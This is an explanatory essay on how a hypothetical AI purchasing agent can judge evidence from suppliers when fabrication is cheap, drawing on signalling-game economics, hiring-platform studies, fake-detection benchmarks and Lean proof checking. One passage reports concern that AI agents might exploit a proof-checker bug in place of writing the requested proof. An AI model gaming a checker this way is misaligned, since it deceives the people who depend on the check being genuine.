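In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), each sender has a *natural action*, which is what it would do if nobody were judging it, and a *gaming ability*, which is how easily it can improve on that action. The receiver wants to know the natural action but sees behaviour that depends on both. As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, this behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. For example, a website may rank near the top of search results because it is relevant or because its owner is good at search optimisation.

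The version in Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, is simple enough to solve by hand. The agent sees

evidence = quality + *m* × *w* × gaming ability,

where *w* is the weight the agent gives the evidence in its decision and *m* measures how easy manipulation is. The more weight the agent gives the evidence, the more it pays to manipulate it. Suppose that quality and gaming ability are independent and vary equally, each with a variance of 1. The best weight, given how suppliers behave, is then 1/(1 + *m*²*w*²). In equilibrium this has to equal the *w* that suppliers responded to, so

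*m*²*w*³ + *w* = 1.

If *m* is 2, the weight *w* is 0.5, and the evidence removes half of the agent's uncertainty about quality (measured by variance). If manipulation becomes five times cheaper, so that *m* is 10, the weight falls to 0.2 and the evidence removes only a fifth of the uncertainty. If every supplier had the same known gaming ability, the agent could subtract the manipulation and learn the exact quality in both cases. The optimistic result depends on suppliers being alike, or on the agent knowing how they differ. Neither condition seems likely on the open web, where some suppliers have forging tools, few scruples or an urgent need for the sale.

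Frankel and Kartik's main result is that a receiver who can commit in advance should give the evidence less weight than it seems to deserve. With *m* = 2, a weight of about 0.42 lowers the agent's average squared error from 0.50 to 0.46, because suppliers manipulate less. This commitment is hard to keep because once suppliers have responded to the lower weight, their evidence is more reliable, and the agent would then do better with a weight of 0.59.

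The same idea helps in the certificate game. If the agent commits to accepting certificates with a probability just below *c*, fabricating loses money, so every certificate is genuine and the agent earns almost 0.4*c*, or about 0.2 when *c* is 0.5. At that value, it has to turn away about half of the certificate holders even though it knows they are all reliable. If suppliers expect it to abandon the commitment, they start fabricating again. The commitment is also harder for one buyer among many. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that ignored useful credit data would only put itself at a disadvantage against its competitors.

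### Evidence with a highest grade

The optimistic models also work only if there is no highest possible claim. Kartik studies the case where there is one. Each type of sender has to exaggerate to stand apart from the type just below it, so the senders eventually run out of higher claims to make. Low-quality senders may still reveal their quality, but those above some level cluster at the highest claim. As the cost of lying falls, this group grows to include nearly all senders.

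Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that 1 is the highest grade anyone can claim, and that exaggerating by *x* costs (*k*/2)*x*² as before. If everyone claims the top grade, the agent treats them all as average, at 0.5. The worst supplier gains 0.5 by claiming it too and pays *k*/2, so the claim is worthwhile whenever *k* is 1 or less. In the equilibria Kartik studies, everyone then claims the top grade and the agent learns nothing about their quality. Without the ceiling, suppliers with *k* = 1 would each exaggerate by 1, and the agent would learn each one's true quality.

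Suppliers either have a certificate or lack it, so reliable suppliers cannot respond to forgery by showing a stronger one. The agent therefore cannot correct for forgery by subtracting inflation from what suppliers show. The same is true of five-star reviews, which are already at the top of the scale.

### What happened when tailored applications became cheap

Job applications on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short remote jobs, offer a test of these ideas. Before language models, a proposal tailored to the job took time to write. In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that wrote one with a single click, and employers could not see who had used it. Because the employers are human, the results show how people respond when a signal becomes easy to produce, and an AI agent may respond differently.

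Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, collected about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs from 2021 to 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job post, and they measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the post and the application. Before the release of ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

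After language models spread, this premium fell sharply. Tailoring no longer predicted whether the hired worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the platform's tool, workers tended to have spent less time on the better-tailored ones.

Galdin and Silbert fitted a model in Spence's style to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with no signal from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages more than made up for weaker workers.

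Trade collapses in the supplier game, but hires per job fall by only 1.5% in the simulation. Most employers still find someone worth hiring at the going price, so losing the signal mainly changes whom they hire. The purchasing agent won't buy without evidence because its suppliers are too bad on average. In both cases, the honest or able senders lose the most. The simulation removes the signal completely and leaves out everything else language models changed, such as workers' productivity.

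Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of the tool using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023 for jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a programming language for websites. They measured tailoring by the overlap in key words between a letter and the job post. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (an employer contacting the applicant) fell by 52%. The drop appeared within the first month, including among letters written without the tool. Some of those letters may have come from other AI systems, but the drop fits the theory's prediction that when receivers can't tell which letters took effort, the genuine ones lose value along with the rest.

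Employers also relied more on evidence that was harder to produce. The correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past work on the platform, rose by 22%. A work history is hard to fake because a worker has to complete jobs to build one. This shift may hurt newcomers, who have no history to show. Employers who had recently hired in the same category reduced their reliance on tailoring more than others did, perhaps because they knew the usual applicants well enough to notice the change in their applications. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, but they call this result preliminary because their data end five months after the launch.

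When AI makes writing easier, the writing can become a better or worse signal of the writer's skill. In an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill describes a model in which the outcome depends on the covariance between a person's skill and how much AI improves their application. If AI helps less skilled applicants most, they catch up and the employer can't tell the groups apart. If it helps skilled applicants most, the gap widens and employers should want everyone to use it. Suppose a skilled applicant's pitch would score 7 without AI and an unskilled applicant's would score 5. If AI adds 1 point to the skilled applicant's score and 3 to the unskilled applicant's, both score 8. If it adds 3 and 1 instead, they score 10 and 6.

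Cover letters seem to be the first kind of case. Cui and colleagues found that the tool improved tailoring most for workers who had previously tailored least. *Labor market signals* (2026), which reports two field experiments on cover letters, likewise found that language models helped weaker applicants most. The improvements were mostly in standardised parts of the letter that mattered little to recruiters, so they did not win applicants more interviews. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

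Cowgill gives AI-generated art as a possible example of the second kind, since a trained artist can describe a picture more precisely and get more from the same program. He also suggests that AI often favours the less skilled because the best people already score close to the maximum on many tests. A purchasing agent might therefore learn more by asking suppliers to solve a difficult engineering problem than by asking for a certificate, as long as reliable suppliers can do more with the same tools than unreliable ones.

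## Which fabrications can reasoning detect, and how reliably must it do so?

So far, the purchasing agent has been unable to tell a fabricated certificate from a genuine one. But a careful reader can catch some fabrications, and how many depends partly on the kind of claim. The agent can check a calculation or a program directly, but a supplier's report that its last hundred deliveries were on time contains nothing to check. Many claims fall somewhere in between.

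### Evidence that carries its own test

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct one day later, long before anyone could have read it.

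The certification rests on four checks. The hypothesis statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. None of these checks depends on who wrote the proof or why, so they would work equally well on a file from someone known to lie.

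This works because the agent only has to check the proof, which is mechanical even when finding it was extremely hard for the sender. A false statement has no valid proof, so no sender, however well resourced, can fabricate one that a sound checker accepts.

The checker might have a bug, though. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people began to wonder whether an AI agent would exploit one instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being told to. Lean's developers responded to the concern by encouraging many independent checkers (there are now 36) and by writing checkers that are formally proved correct. Two of the formally verified checkers checked the Riemann proof.

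A checker also can't verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. If the assumptions contradict each other, for example, the theorem applies to nothing and has a trivial proof, which every checker will accept.

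The gap can also be easy to see. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. In other cases, reading the statement takes a lot of work. The statement of one recent computer-checked theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Better reasoning should help here, since everything the reader needs is in the file.

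The purchasing agent can use the same approach for some of what suppliers send. It can redo a price calculation or run a supplier's program on inputs it chooses. It should run the program in isolation because unknown code can delete files, as the blog's author did with 13 million lines of AI-generated Lean. But a test covers only the inputs tried, and most of what the agent wants to know about a supplier, such as whether its factory exists, can't be checked by calculation. A false report that the factory exists can be as well written as a true one.

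### Claims that have to fit other facts

Reasoning can still detect some fabricated reports, because parts of a report have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a study reports that 20 people rated a product on a whole-number scale and that the average was 3.47. The sum of 20 whole numbers is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05, and 3.47 is impossible. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes a family of such checks, called GRIM, and a program called statcheck that tests whether reported statistics agree with each other, but notes that these tools were not designed for papers written entirely by a language model. A fabricator who invents the raw data and then computes the averages from them will pass every check of this kind.

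Details are more useful as evidence if they have to match something the sender doesn't control. Suppose each detail in a false story has a one-in-two chance of matching what the agent already knows, while details in a true story always match. One matching detail then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the story being true. Ten independent matches have a combined ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so each detail a liar adds increases the risk of being caught. This calculation applies only if the agent knows the facts and the liar has to guess them. If the liar can look them up, every detail matches and the ratio stays at 1, however many details there are.

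In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), coding agents changed the names, addresses and identifying numbers in 47 genuine financial documents to produce 134 forgeries, such as bank statements and payslips for loan applicants who didn't exist. Three experienced reviewers each assessed one applicant's documents without knowing that anyone had altered them. They gave a reason that pointed to an actual change in only 14 of their 132 judgements, and each time the reason was that two numbers didn't match. Where they complained about a document's appearance, the genuine original looked the same.

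| Contradictions in the file | Judgements | Judgements that noticed the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Within the document | 23 | 9 |
| Only with another document | 78 | 5 |
| None | 31 | 0 |

The study is small and included no genuine files for comparison, but it suggests how much patient checking could add. A reader who compared every number with every other could have found contradictions in 101 of the 132 files, about 77%. An AI agent can do that easily. The editing software had produced these contradictions by accident, and Ren and colleagues knowingly left them in. A forger can run the same comparison just as easily, and could have removed the contradictions before sending the files.

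Readers also miss fabrications that a quick search would expose. For example, a search can expose a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, because the sender doesn't control the publication record. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that a company's scan found 50 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference with at least one invented citation that the peer reviewers hadn't flagged.

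### When one sender controls every input

If a single party controls everything an agent reads, including its search results, tool outputs, messages and stored notes, that party can make an unreliable supplier look exactly like a reliable one. Every signal then has a likelihood ratio of 1, however well the agent reasons. Looking for contradictions doesn't help, because the same party controls everything the agent compares and can keep it consistent.

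The agent still has what it knew beforehand, including what its model learned in training. It can also rely on a proof or calculation if it does the checking itself, on a machine the sender can't tamper with. A tool output that reads "proof verified" is only another report. The people who checked the Riemann proof took a similar precaution by running the checkers on an exported file of plain data, out of reach of any malicious code in the original.

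Few senders control everything an agent sees, but a supplier can come close. A purchasing agent might start at the supplier's website and follow links to a testing laboratory and a page of customer reviews, all of which the supplier set up.

### How high the detection rate has to be

Let the *detection rate*, *d*, be the probability that the agent detects a fabricated certificate. Assume for now that the agent never mistakes a genuine certificate for a fake, and that a supplier caught fabricating loses the sale but pays no penalty. Fabricating a certificate costs *c*, as before.

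If every unreliable supplier fabricates a certificate, then out of every 100 suppliers the agent sees 40 genuine certificates and 60(1 − *d*) fabricated ones that it fails to catch. Buying from all of them earns

0.4 − 0.6(1 − *d*) = 0.6*d* − 0.2

per supplier, which is positive only if *d* is above 1/3.

When the detection rate *d* is below 1/3, the agent earns nothing, because as detection improves, more of the unreliable suppliers fabricate certificates, until an uncaught certificate again gives a posterior of one half. At *d* = 1/3 all the unreliable suppliers are fabricating, so further improvements in detection benefit the agent.

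Fabrication stops only when it is no longer profitable. If the agent detects a fabricated certificate with probability *d*, the certificate gets through with probability 1 − *d*. If forging it costs a fraction *c* of what a sale brings in, forgery loses money when 1 − *d* is less than *c*, or equivalently when *d* exceeds 1 − *c*. For example, if a forgery costs 1% of what a sale brings in, the agent has to catch more than 99% of forgeries.

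| Detection rate *d* (with *c* = 0.01) | Unreliable suppliers who fabricate | Posterior after an uncaught certificate | Sales by the 40 reliable suppliers | Agent earns per supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 50% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5/6 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | all | 57% | 40 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | all | 87% | 40 | 0.34 |
| above 0.99 | none | 100% | 40 | 0.40 |

(If forging costs more than 2/3 of a sale, detection drives out fabrication before *d* reaches 1/3, and the agent earns the full 0.40 from then on.)

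The agent can do well without stopping fabrication. At a detection rate of 90%, every unreliable supplier still tries to fabricate evidence, but the agent gets 85% of the value of perfect information. Reliable suppliers benefit at a lower detection rate, going from almost no sales to all 40 as soon as the rate, *d*, passes 1/3. Detection therefore helps this agent more than a higher forging cost, which gave it no benefit until *c* passed 1.

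Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, derive the same threshold for a sender that commits to a rule in advance, like the trade association that certifies suppliers. If *μ* is the prior and *t* is the posterior at which the receiver is willing to act, better detection is worth nothing to the receiver until *d* exceeds

1 − *μ*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *μ*)),

which is 1/3 when *μ* is 0.4 and *t* is 0.5. Below that, the sender makes up for better detection by lying more. Above it, the sender also starts to lie in the other direction, sometimes describing a reliable supplier as unreliable. If the agent catches that lie, it knows the supplier is reliable and buys. If it doesn't, it is still just willing to buy. These lies let the association take back some of the agent's gain: at *d* = 0.5 the agent earns about 0.07 per supplier, compared with 0.10 when suppliers act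 on their own.

People may not behave this way. In a laboratory experiment by the economist Samad, senders lied no more often when a fact-checking device flagged some false messages than when there was no device. Samad attributes this to a dislike of lying. It's unclear whether a supplier's automated sales agent would hold back for the same reason.

Real detectors also raise false alarms. *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* accounts for these and finds that improving a detector makes low-quality senders lie more at first, and less only once the detector is fairly good.

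### Many attempts and many fabrications

An agent that detects 95% of fabrications would earn 0.37 if each supplier could make only one attempt. If a supplier can try 50 times, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The agent's earnings reach zero well before 50 attempts. After 22, the chance of catching all of them is below 1/3, and an agent that buys whenever one gets through would do better to stop buying. To keep the chance of a success in 50 attempts below 5%, the agent would have to detect about 99.9% of fabrications.

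Retrying is cheap for the supplier, who needs 1/(1 − *d*) attempts on average, which is 20 here. At 0.01 each, they cost a fifth of what the sale brings in.

An agent with a good memory could stop this. If it never raises false alarms, a single caught forgery proves that the supplier is unreliable, and the agent can ignore whatever that supplier sends afterwards. The supplier then has to return under new names or approach agents that don't share records. The supplier could also test forgeries privately on a copy of the agent's model and send only the version that worked.

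The assumption of independence is only approximate. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on whether portraits were photographs or AI images. Over six runs with different example images in the prompt, the models changed their verdict at least once on about a quarter of the portraits. GPT-5.5 changed 9% of its answers when it got the identical prompt again. So resending a rejected forgery sometimes works. Other errors are systematic, so a forger who finds a method that gets through can keep using it.

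A sender can also *flood* the agent with fabrications that compete with a genuine item. Suppose that 1,000 fabricated test reports surround one genuine report, and that the agent's filter lets through 1% of fabricated reports and 99% of genuine ones. On average, 10 fabricated reports and 0.99 genuine ones get through, so the probability that a passed report is genuine is 0.99/10.99, or about 9%. Passing the filter is strong evidence that a report is genuine, with a likelihood ratio of 99, but the prior odds were 1 to 1,000. For a passed report to be more likely genuine than not, the filter would have to stop about 99.9% of the fabrications. If the sender published 10,000, it would have to stop about 99.99%.

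### How well current models detect fabrications

Most text detectors check whether an AI wrote a text, not whether it is true. This doesn't tell a purchasing agent whether to believe a supplier's letter, since an honest supplier may use a language model and a dishonest one may write by hand. Language models are also poor at detecting deception. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), they correctly classified statements as truthful or deceptive 54.6% of the time, about as often as people do. Accuracy ranged from 50.9% to 58.8% across different psychological theories of deception.

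Models are much better at recognising AI authorship. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the leading closed models now match specialised detectors, clearly beat open-weight models, and almost never mistake human writing for AI writing. Specialised detectors rarely make this mistake either. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the commercial detector Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. Text that a person wrote and an AI polished is harder to classify. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites research in which detectors frequently labelled AI-polished reviews as AI-written, which would mean hundreds of wrongful accusations at a large conference.

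The detectors' main weakness is text from new models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts in its test. But *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Pangram classified 66% of that model's research abstracts as entirely human. A detection rate of 34% would barely pass the threshold in the supplier game. An updated version of Pangram did much better two months later, but *SnapJudge* (2026) found that Pangram 4 recognised at most a quarter of mathematical passages from the later models GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, and only 11% of the proofs by GPT-6 Astra. The paper's own detector caught 27% of those proofs, and 65% after retraining on a small amount of text from the new models. A forger can therefore gain an advantage by switching to the newest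 model, and *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) notes that researchers are actively using each model for shorter periods.

The best models have recently overtaken people at telling AI images from real photographs. Kim and colleagues compared models with 1,667 adults, who were right about 85% of the time. Adults in their twenties were right 88.5% of the time, and no model released by June 2026 clearly beat them. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, and it reached 94.3% in a pilot run at maximum reasoning effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught every AI image but also mistook 22.7% of the real photographs for AI images.

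Suppose the purchasing agent judged certificates as well as these two models judged portraits, and every unreliable supplier fabricated one. With Sol's error rates, the agent would accept 98.5% of genuine certificates and 12.9% of forged ones, and earn about 0.32 per supplier. With Fable's, it would accept no forgeries but reject more than a fifth of the reliable suppliers, and earn about 0.31. The agent would earn almost the same either way, but reliable suppliers would be much better off with Sol's error rates.

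General capability did not reliably predict performance in this test. Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's flagship, scored 64.0%, almost 23 points below the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' explanations didn't help much either, because they cited overly smooth skin both when they correctly identified AI images and when they mistook real photographs for AI images. *Beyond Generation* (2026) likewise found that some models could identify AI-generated faces while others struggled to beat 50%, and that accuracy depended heavily on which program had made the image. All these studies ask the model directly whether an item is fake, and an agent that can answer correctly may still accept a false document during a longer task.

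The results are worse for documents, which are what the purchasing agent mostly receives. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan et al., 2026) tested nine specialised image detectors on invoices, receipts and similar documents, half of them genuine and half generated or altered by AI. The detectors' average accuracies ranged from 51% to 70%, where guessing would give 50%. They did worst on files that had been digital from the start and in which an image model had changed details such as an amount or a date. When Google's Nano Banana 2 made the changes, the nine detectors scored between 17.5% and 51.1%. A detector that Fu and colleagues then trained on documents averaged 85% overall but scored exactly 50% on these files.

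## When does a more capable receiver do worse?

If nobody reacts to an agent, it can't expect to do worse by looking at free information. It can always ignore what it learns, so it changes its decision only when the change looks like an improvement. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967, and *Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives a short proof based on how the value of a decision depends on the agent's belief.

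If the purchasing agent thinks a supplier is reliable with probability *q*, its best option is worth the larger of 0 and 2*q* − 1. The graph of this value is flat until *q* reaches one half, then rises. Because the graph never bends downward, information that moves the agent's belief up or down around the same average cannot lower the average value. With a prior of 40%, the agent earns nothing without reading certificates. If a quarter of unreliable suppliers fabricate them, reading the certificates raises its earnings to an average of 0.25 per supplier.

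*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the conditions for Good's theorem. The agent's choice must not change how likely each state of the world is, the agent must later act as it now plans to, and its prior must be a proper probability distribution. Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that information can also do harm when other people respond to someone acquiring it. The theorem also guarantees only that the agent *expects* to gain, judging by its own probabilities, which may be badly wrong.

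The agent also has to choose consistently. Feng, Ho and colleagues (2026) note in *Less Rational, More Transparent* that someone whose choices are noisy can do better with less information. Suppose a noisy buyer buys half the time when it expects to break even, 95% of the time when it is 80% sure of a supplier, and 98% of the time when it is 90% sure. If it starts out 90% sure and then gets news that is equally likely to move it to 80% or 100%, its average earnings fall from 0.786 to 0.782. The loss is tiny, but a consistent buyer would not lose anything by getting the news.

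### A wrong model of the sender

Suppose the agent thinks that an unreliable supplier fabricates any given certificate with probability 10%, independently of the others. In fact, every unreliable supplier fabricates every certificate. The agent applies Bayes' rule correctly to its mistaken belief, so it calculates a likelihood ratio of 10 for each certificate and 1,000 for three together. It can pay 0.05 per supplier for a perfectly accurate outside check, and does so whenever it thinks the check is worth more than that.

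| Certificates read per supplier | Agent's belief that the supplier is reliable | What the agent thinks a check is worth | Agent earns per supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 87% | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 0.015 | −0.20 |
| 3 | over 99.8% | 0.0015 | −0.20 |

The true probability is 40% in every row. An agent that reads one certificate still has enough doubt to pay for the check. An agent that reads two skips the check, buys from everyone, and loses money. It reasons correctly from a bad model of the suppliers, so reading more makes it more confident in a mistake. Part of the problem is that the agent treats the forgeries as independent. Even if only 10% of unreliable suppliers fabricated, a supplier that forges one certificate might well forge all three, and the three together would then have a likelihood ratio of only 10.

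An agent that anticipates this problem can largely avoid it. Suppose it assigns a 5% chance to all unreliable suppliers fabricating everything. The combined ratio then can't exceed 20, so the belief never rises above about 93%, however many certificates the agent reads. The check stays worth about 0.07, and the agent keeps running it. The agent can also detect widespread fabrication by counting certificates. If only 10% of unreliable suppliers fabricated, about 46 of every 100 suppliers would show a certificate. Ten certificate holders in a row are more than 2,000 times as likely if all unreliable suppliers fabricate than if only 10% do.

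Counting fails if the sender can imitate the statistics of an honest source. Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, study receivers who reason perfectly but don't know the sender's motives. Suppose a review site tests a supplier repeatedly, and each test is right 75% of the time. An honest site publishes what it finds, so a reliable supplier gets 75% good reviews and an unreliable one gets 25%. A site paid by the supplier publishes 75% good reviews whatever it finds.

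After endless reviews, 75% of them good, the agent can rule out only the combination of an honest site and an unreliable supplier. If it started with a 40% chance that the supplier is reliable and an even chance that the site is honest, it ends with a 57% chance that the supplier is reliable. If it had assumed the site was honest, it would be certain of the supplier's reliability. If it had given the site only a 30% chance of being honest, it would end at 49% and not buy, even when the site is honest and the supplier reliable. Understanding motives protects the agent from false certainty here, but more reviews can't bring it any closer to the truth.

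Cheng and Hsiaw also consider a sender who wants receivers to choose wrongly and reports the opposite of what it sees. A receiver who thinks the sender is equally likely to be this kind or honest learns nothing from its reports. A policymaker who thinks receivers trust a doubtful sender too much may want to limit the sender to one message, because unlimited messages would make receivers easier to mislead.

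### When the sender knows what the receiver can find out

Better access to information can also change what other people are willing to tell the agent. Suppose half of all suppliers are reliable, and the agent now gains 2 by buying from a reliable supplier and loses 3 by buying from an unreliable one. It should buy only if it is more than 60% sure that the supplier is reliable. It consults an adviser who judges suppliers correctly 80% of the time and wants the agent to buy whenever the supplier is more than 40% likely to be reliable.

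With no other information, the agent can trust this adviser. After a favourable judgement the probability is 80%, and after an unfavourable one it is 20%. Either way, the agent and the adviser agree on what to do. The agent earns 0.50 per supplier.

Suppose the agent now has its own test, which is right 75% of the time. If the adviser is favourable but the test is not, the probability is 57%, which is too low for the agent. It therefore buys only if both are favourable, so the adviser's recommendation matters only when the test is favourable. An adviser who thinks badly of a supplier considers only that case, in which the probability is 43%, high enough for the adviser to recommend the purchase. Since the adviser now recommends every supplier, the agent has to rely on its test alone and earns 0.375, a quarter less than it did without the test.

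The agent does worse only because the adviser knows it has become better at verification. If the agent kept the test secret, the adviser would stay honest and the agent would earn 0.525. Even an agent that foresees this problem can't solve it by promising to ignore the test, because it would want to break the promise after seeing a bad result, and the adviser knows that. If the test were as accurate as the adviser, a disagreement between them would leave the probability at exactly 50%, and even a very small difference between the agent's and the adviser's interests could end honest advice.

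Whitmeyer (2020), in *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?*, cites a general result by Neyman that extra information can't hurt a player if the others don't know about it. Whitmeyer then works out when a receiver can safely learn something publicly before a fully informed sender speaks. These conditions don't cover the adviser example above, because that adviser makes mistakes. If the receiver cares only about the state and its own action, and the players reach the equilibrium that is best for it, learning never hurts when there are two states, or in cheap talk with two actions. Learning can hurt when there are three states and three actions. In one of Whitmeyer's examples, the receiver's expected payoff falls from 1.288 to 1.279. Sometimes the early news makes the receiver too confident that the sender is of the lowest type for any equilibrium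 to let it tell the highest type from the lowest.

A sender can also stop providing evidence in models where it commits to a disclosure rule in advance. In *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021), the receiver can buy further information after seeing what the sender provides. One case solved in the paper fits an agent planning its stock. Demand will rise or fall with equal probability, and the agent can raise or lower its order by one or two truckloads, or leave it unchanged. The agent wants to change its order by two truckloads in the direction demand moves, while the supplier wants it to change by only one. Each side's loss is again the squared distance between the actual change and the one it wanted.

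The supplier commits to a way of forecasting demand. If the agent can't investigate for itself, the forecast that benefits the supplier most leaves the agent 87.5% sure of the direction. At that point the agent is still willing to order one truckload, but if it were any surer it would order two. An agent that is indifferent between the two orders has a good reason to investigate if it can. To prevent this, the supplier makes the forecast vaguer, so that one truckload is clearly the best choice and research isn't worth its price.

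| Price of research (per unit of uncertainty removed) | How sure the forecast makes the agent | Agent's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| research impossible | 87.5% | 2.00 |
| 15 | 84.4% | 2.25 |
| 6 | 79.2% | 2.67 |
| just below 6 | 100% | 0 |

The agent never investigates in any row. As research gets cheaper, the agent receives a worse forecast, until research is so cheap that the supplier can no longer keep the agent from choosing two truckloads. The supplier then does best to reveal everything. A moderate improvement in verification therefore hurts this agent, while a large one helps it a lot. The agent already anticipates all this in equilibrium, so anticipating it doesn't protect the agent. Matysková and Montes conclude that a receiver might prefer to commit to having no other sources.

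They also prove that cheaper research never hurts in a large class of games with two states and two actions, as long as the receiver can choose how thorough its research is. If the test's accuracy is fixed, a lower cost can hurt. In the original supplier game with the trade association, the agent earned nothing. With a free test that is right 80% of the time, it earns 0.20 per supplier, the same as the test would earn it without the association. If the test costs 0.07, the agent earns 0.25.

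The agent does better with the more expensive test because the association changes its rule. When the test is free, the association leaves many doubtful suppliers for the agent to test, mixed so that a pass barely justifies a purchase. When the test is priced at 0.07, the association does better by making its certificate convincing enough that the agent doesn't test, and suppliers holding the certificate are then reliable 73% of the time.

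### Buyers who gain from a handicap

A less capable receiver can do better when the sender adapts to the receiver's abilities. Feng and colleagues prove that a sender who commits in advance does best by giving less rational receivers at least as much information as more rational ones. The trade association's usual certificate leaves a buyer exactly 50% sure that a supplier is reliable, so the noisy buyer described earlier would accept it only half the time. The association therefore makes the certificate more convincing by certifying only about 19 unreliable suppliers instead of 40. The noisy buyer then earns about 0.175 per supplier, while the rational one earns 0.

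A limit on what the receiver can do may have the same effect. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) opens with the example of a professor who praises two graduates equally until the hiring committee says that it can interview only one. The professor then admits which is stronger, because the professor wants to place both but would rather see the stronger one get the only interview.

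In the supplier game, suppose the association earns a fee of 1 when a reliable supplier makes a sale and 0.9 when an unreliable one does, perhaps because of complaints. If the agent can buy from any number of suppliers, the association still certifies 80, and the agent earns nothing. Now suppose the agent can buy from at most 50 of every 100 suppliers. If the association certified 80, the agent would choose 50 of them at random, half of them unreliable, and the association would earn 47.5 in fees. It earns more, 49, by certifying the 40 reliable suppliers and only 10 unreliable ones. The agent then earns 0.30 per supplier.

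Su and colleagues prove that with two states and two actions, a tighter limit never hurts a receiver facing a sender with partly shared interests of this kind, as long as the limit still allows the right decision in every case. Here that means allowing at least 40 purchases. The result does not extend to three states, and they give an example in which a tighter limit makes the receiver do worse.

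A capable agent could try to copy these handicaps by announcing that it will buy only when it is 75% sure. Like the earlier commitment to turn away some certificate holders, though, this one is tempting to break. A spending limit that the agent's owner sets, and that the agent can't change, is easier to believe. (Adding a second sender doesn't reliably solve the problem either, since *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) shows that it can leave the receiver worse off when disclosure is costly.)

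### Correcting one error to plant another

An agent that can follow an argument may still not ask what else would explain the same facts. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) models a sender who can't falsify data but can choose which variables to reveal and propose a causal story about them. A *naïve* receiver accepts any story that fits the data it has seen, though it keeps its current story until new data contradict it. A *sophisticated* receiver accepts a causal claim only if it holds in every story that fits the data.

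One of their examples, which they call "persuasion by nitpicking", can be applied to suppliers. Reliable suppliers tend to join a trade association and to get more repeat orders. The agent correctly believes that reliability leads to membership, but it has the other link backwards and thinks that repeat orders make suppliers reliable through practice. The association wants the agent to believe that membership makes suppliers reliable, so that the agent will pay for its suppliers to join.

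The agent mistakenly thinks that repeat orders cause reliability, and this happens to protect it from the association's claim that membership does too. If both were separate causes of reliability, they would be unrelated across suppliers as a whole but linked among equally reliable ones. In the data, suppliers with more repeat orders are more often members, but this link disappears among equally reliable suppliers. The agent can therefore reject the association's claim as long as it thinks that repeat orders cause reliability.

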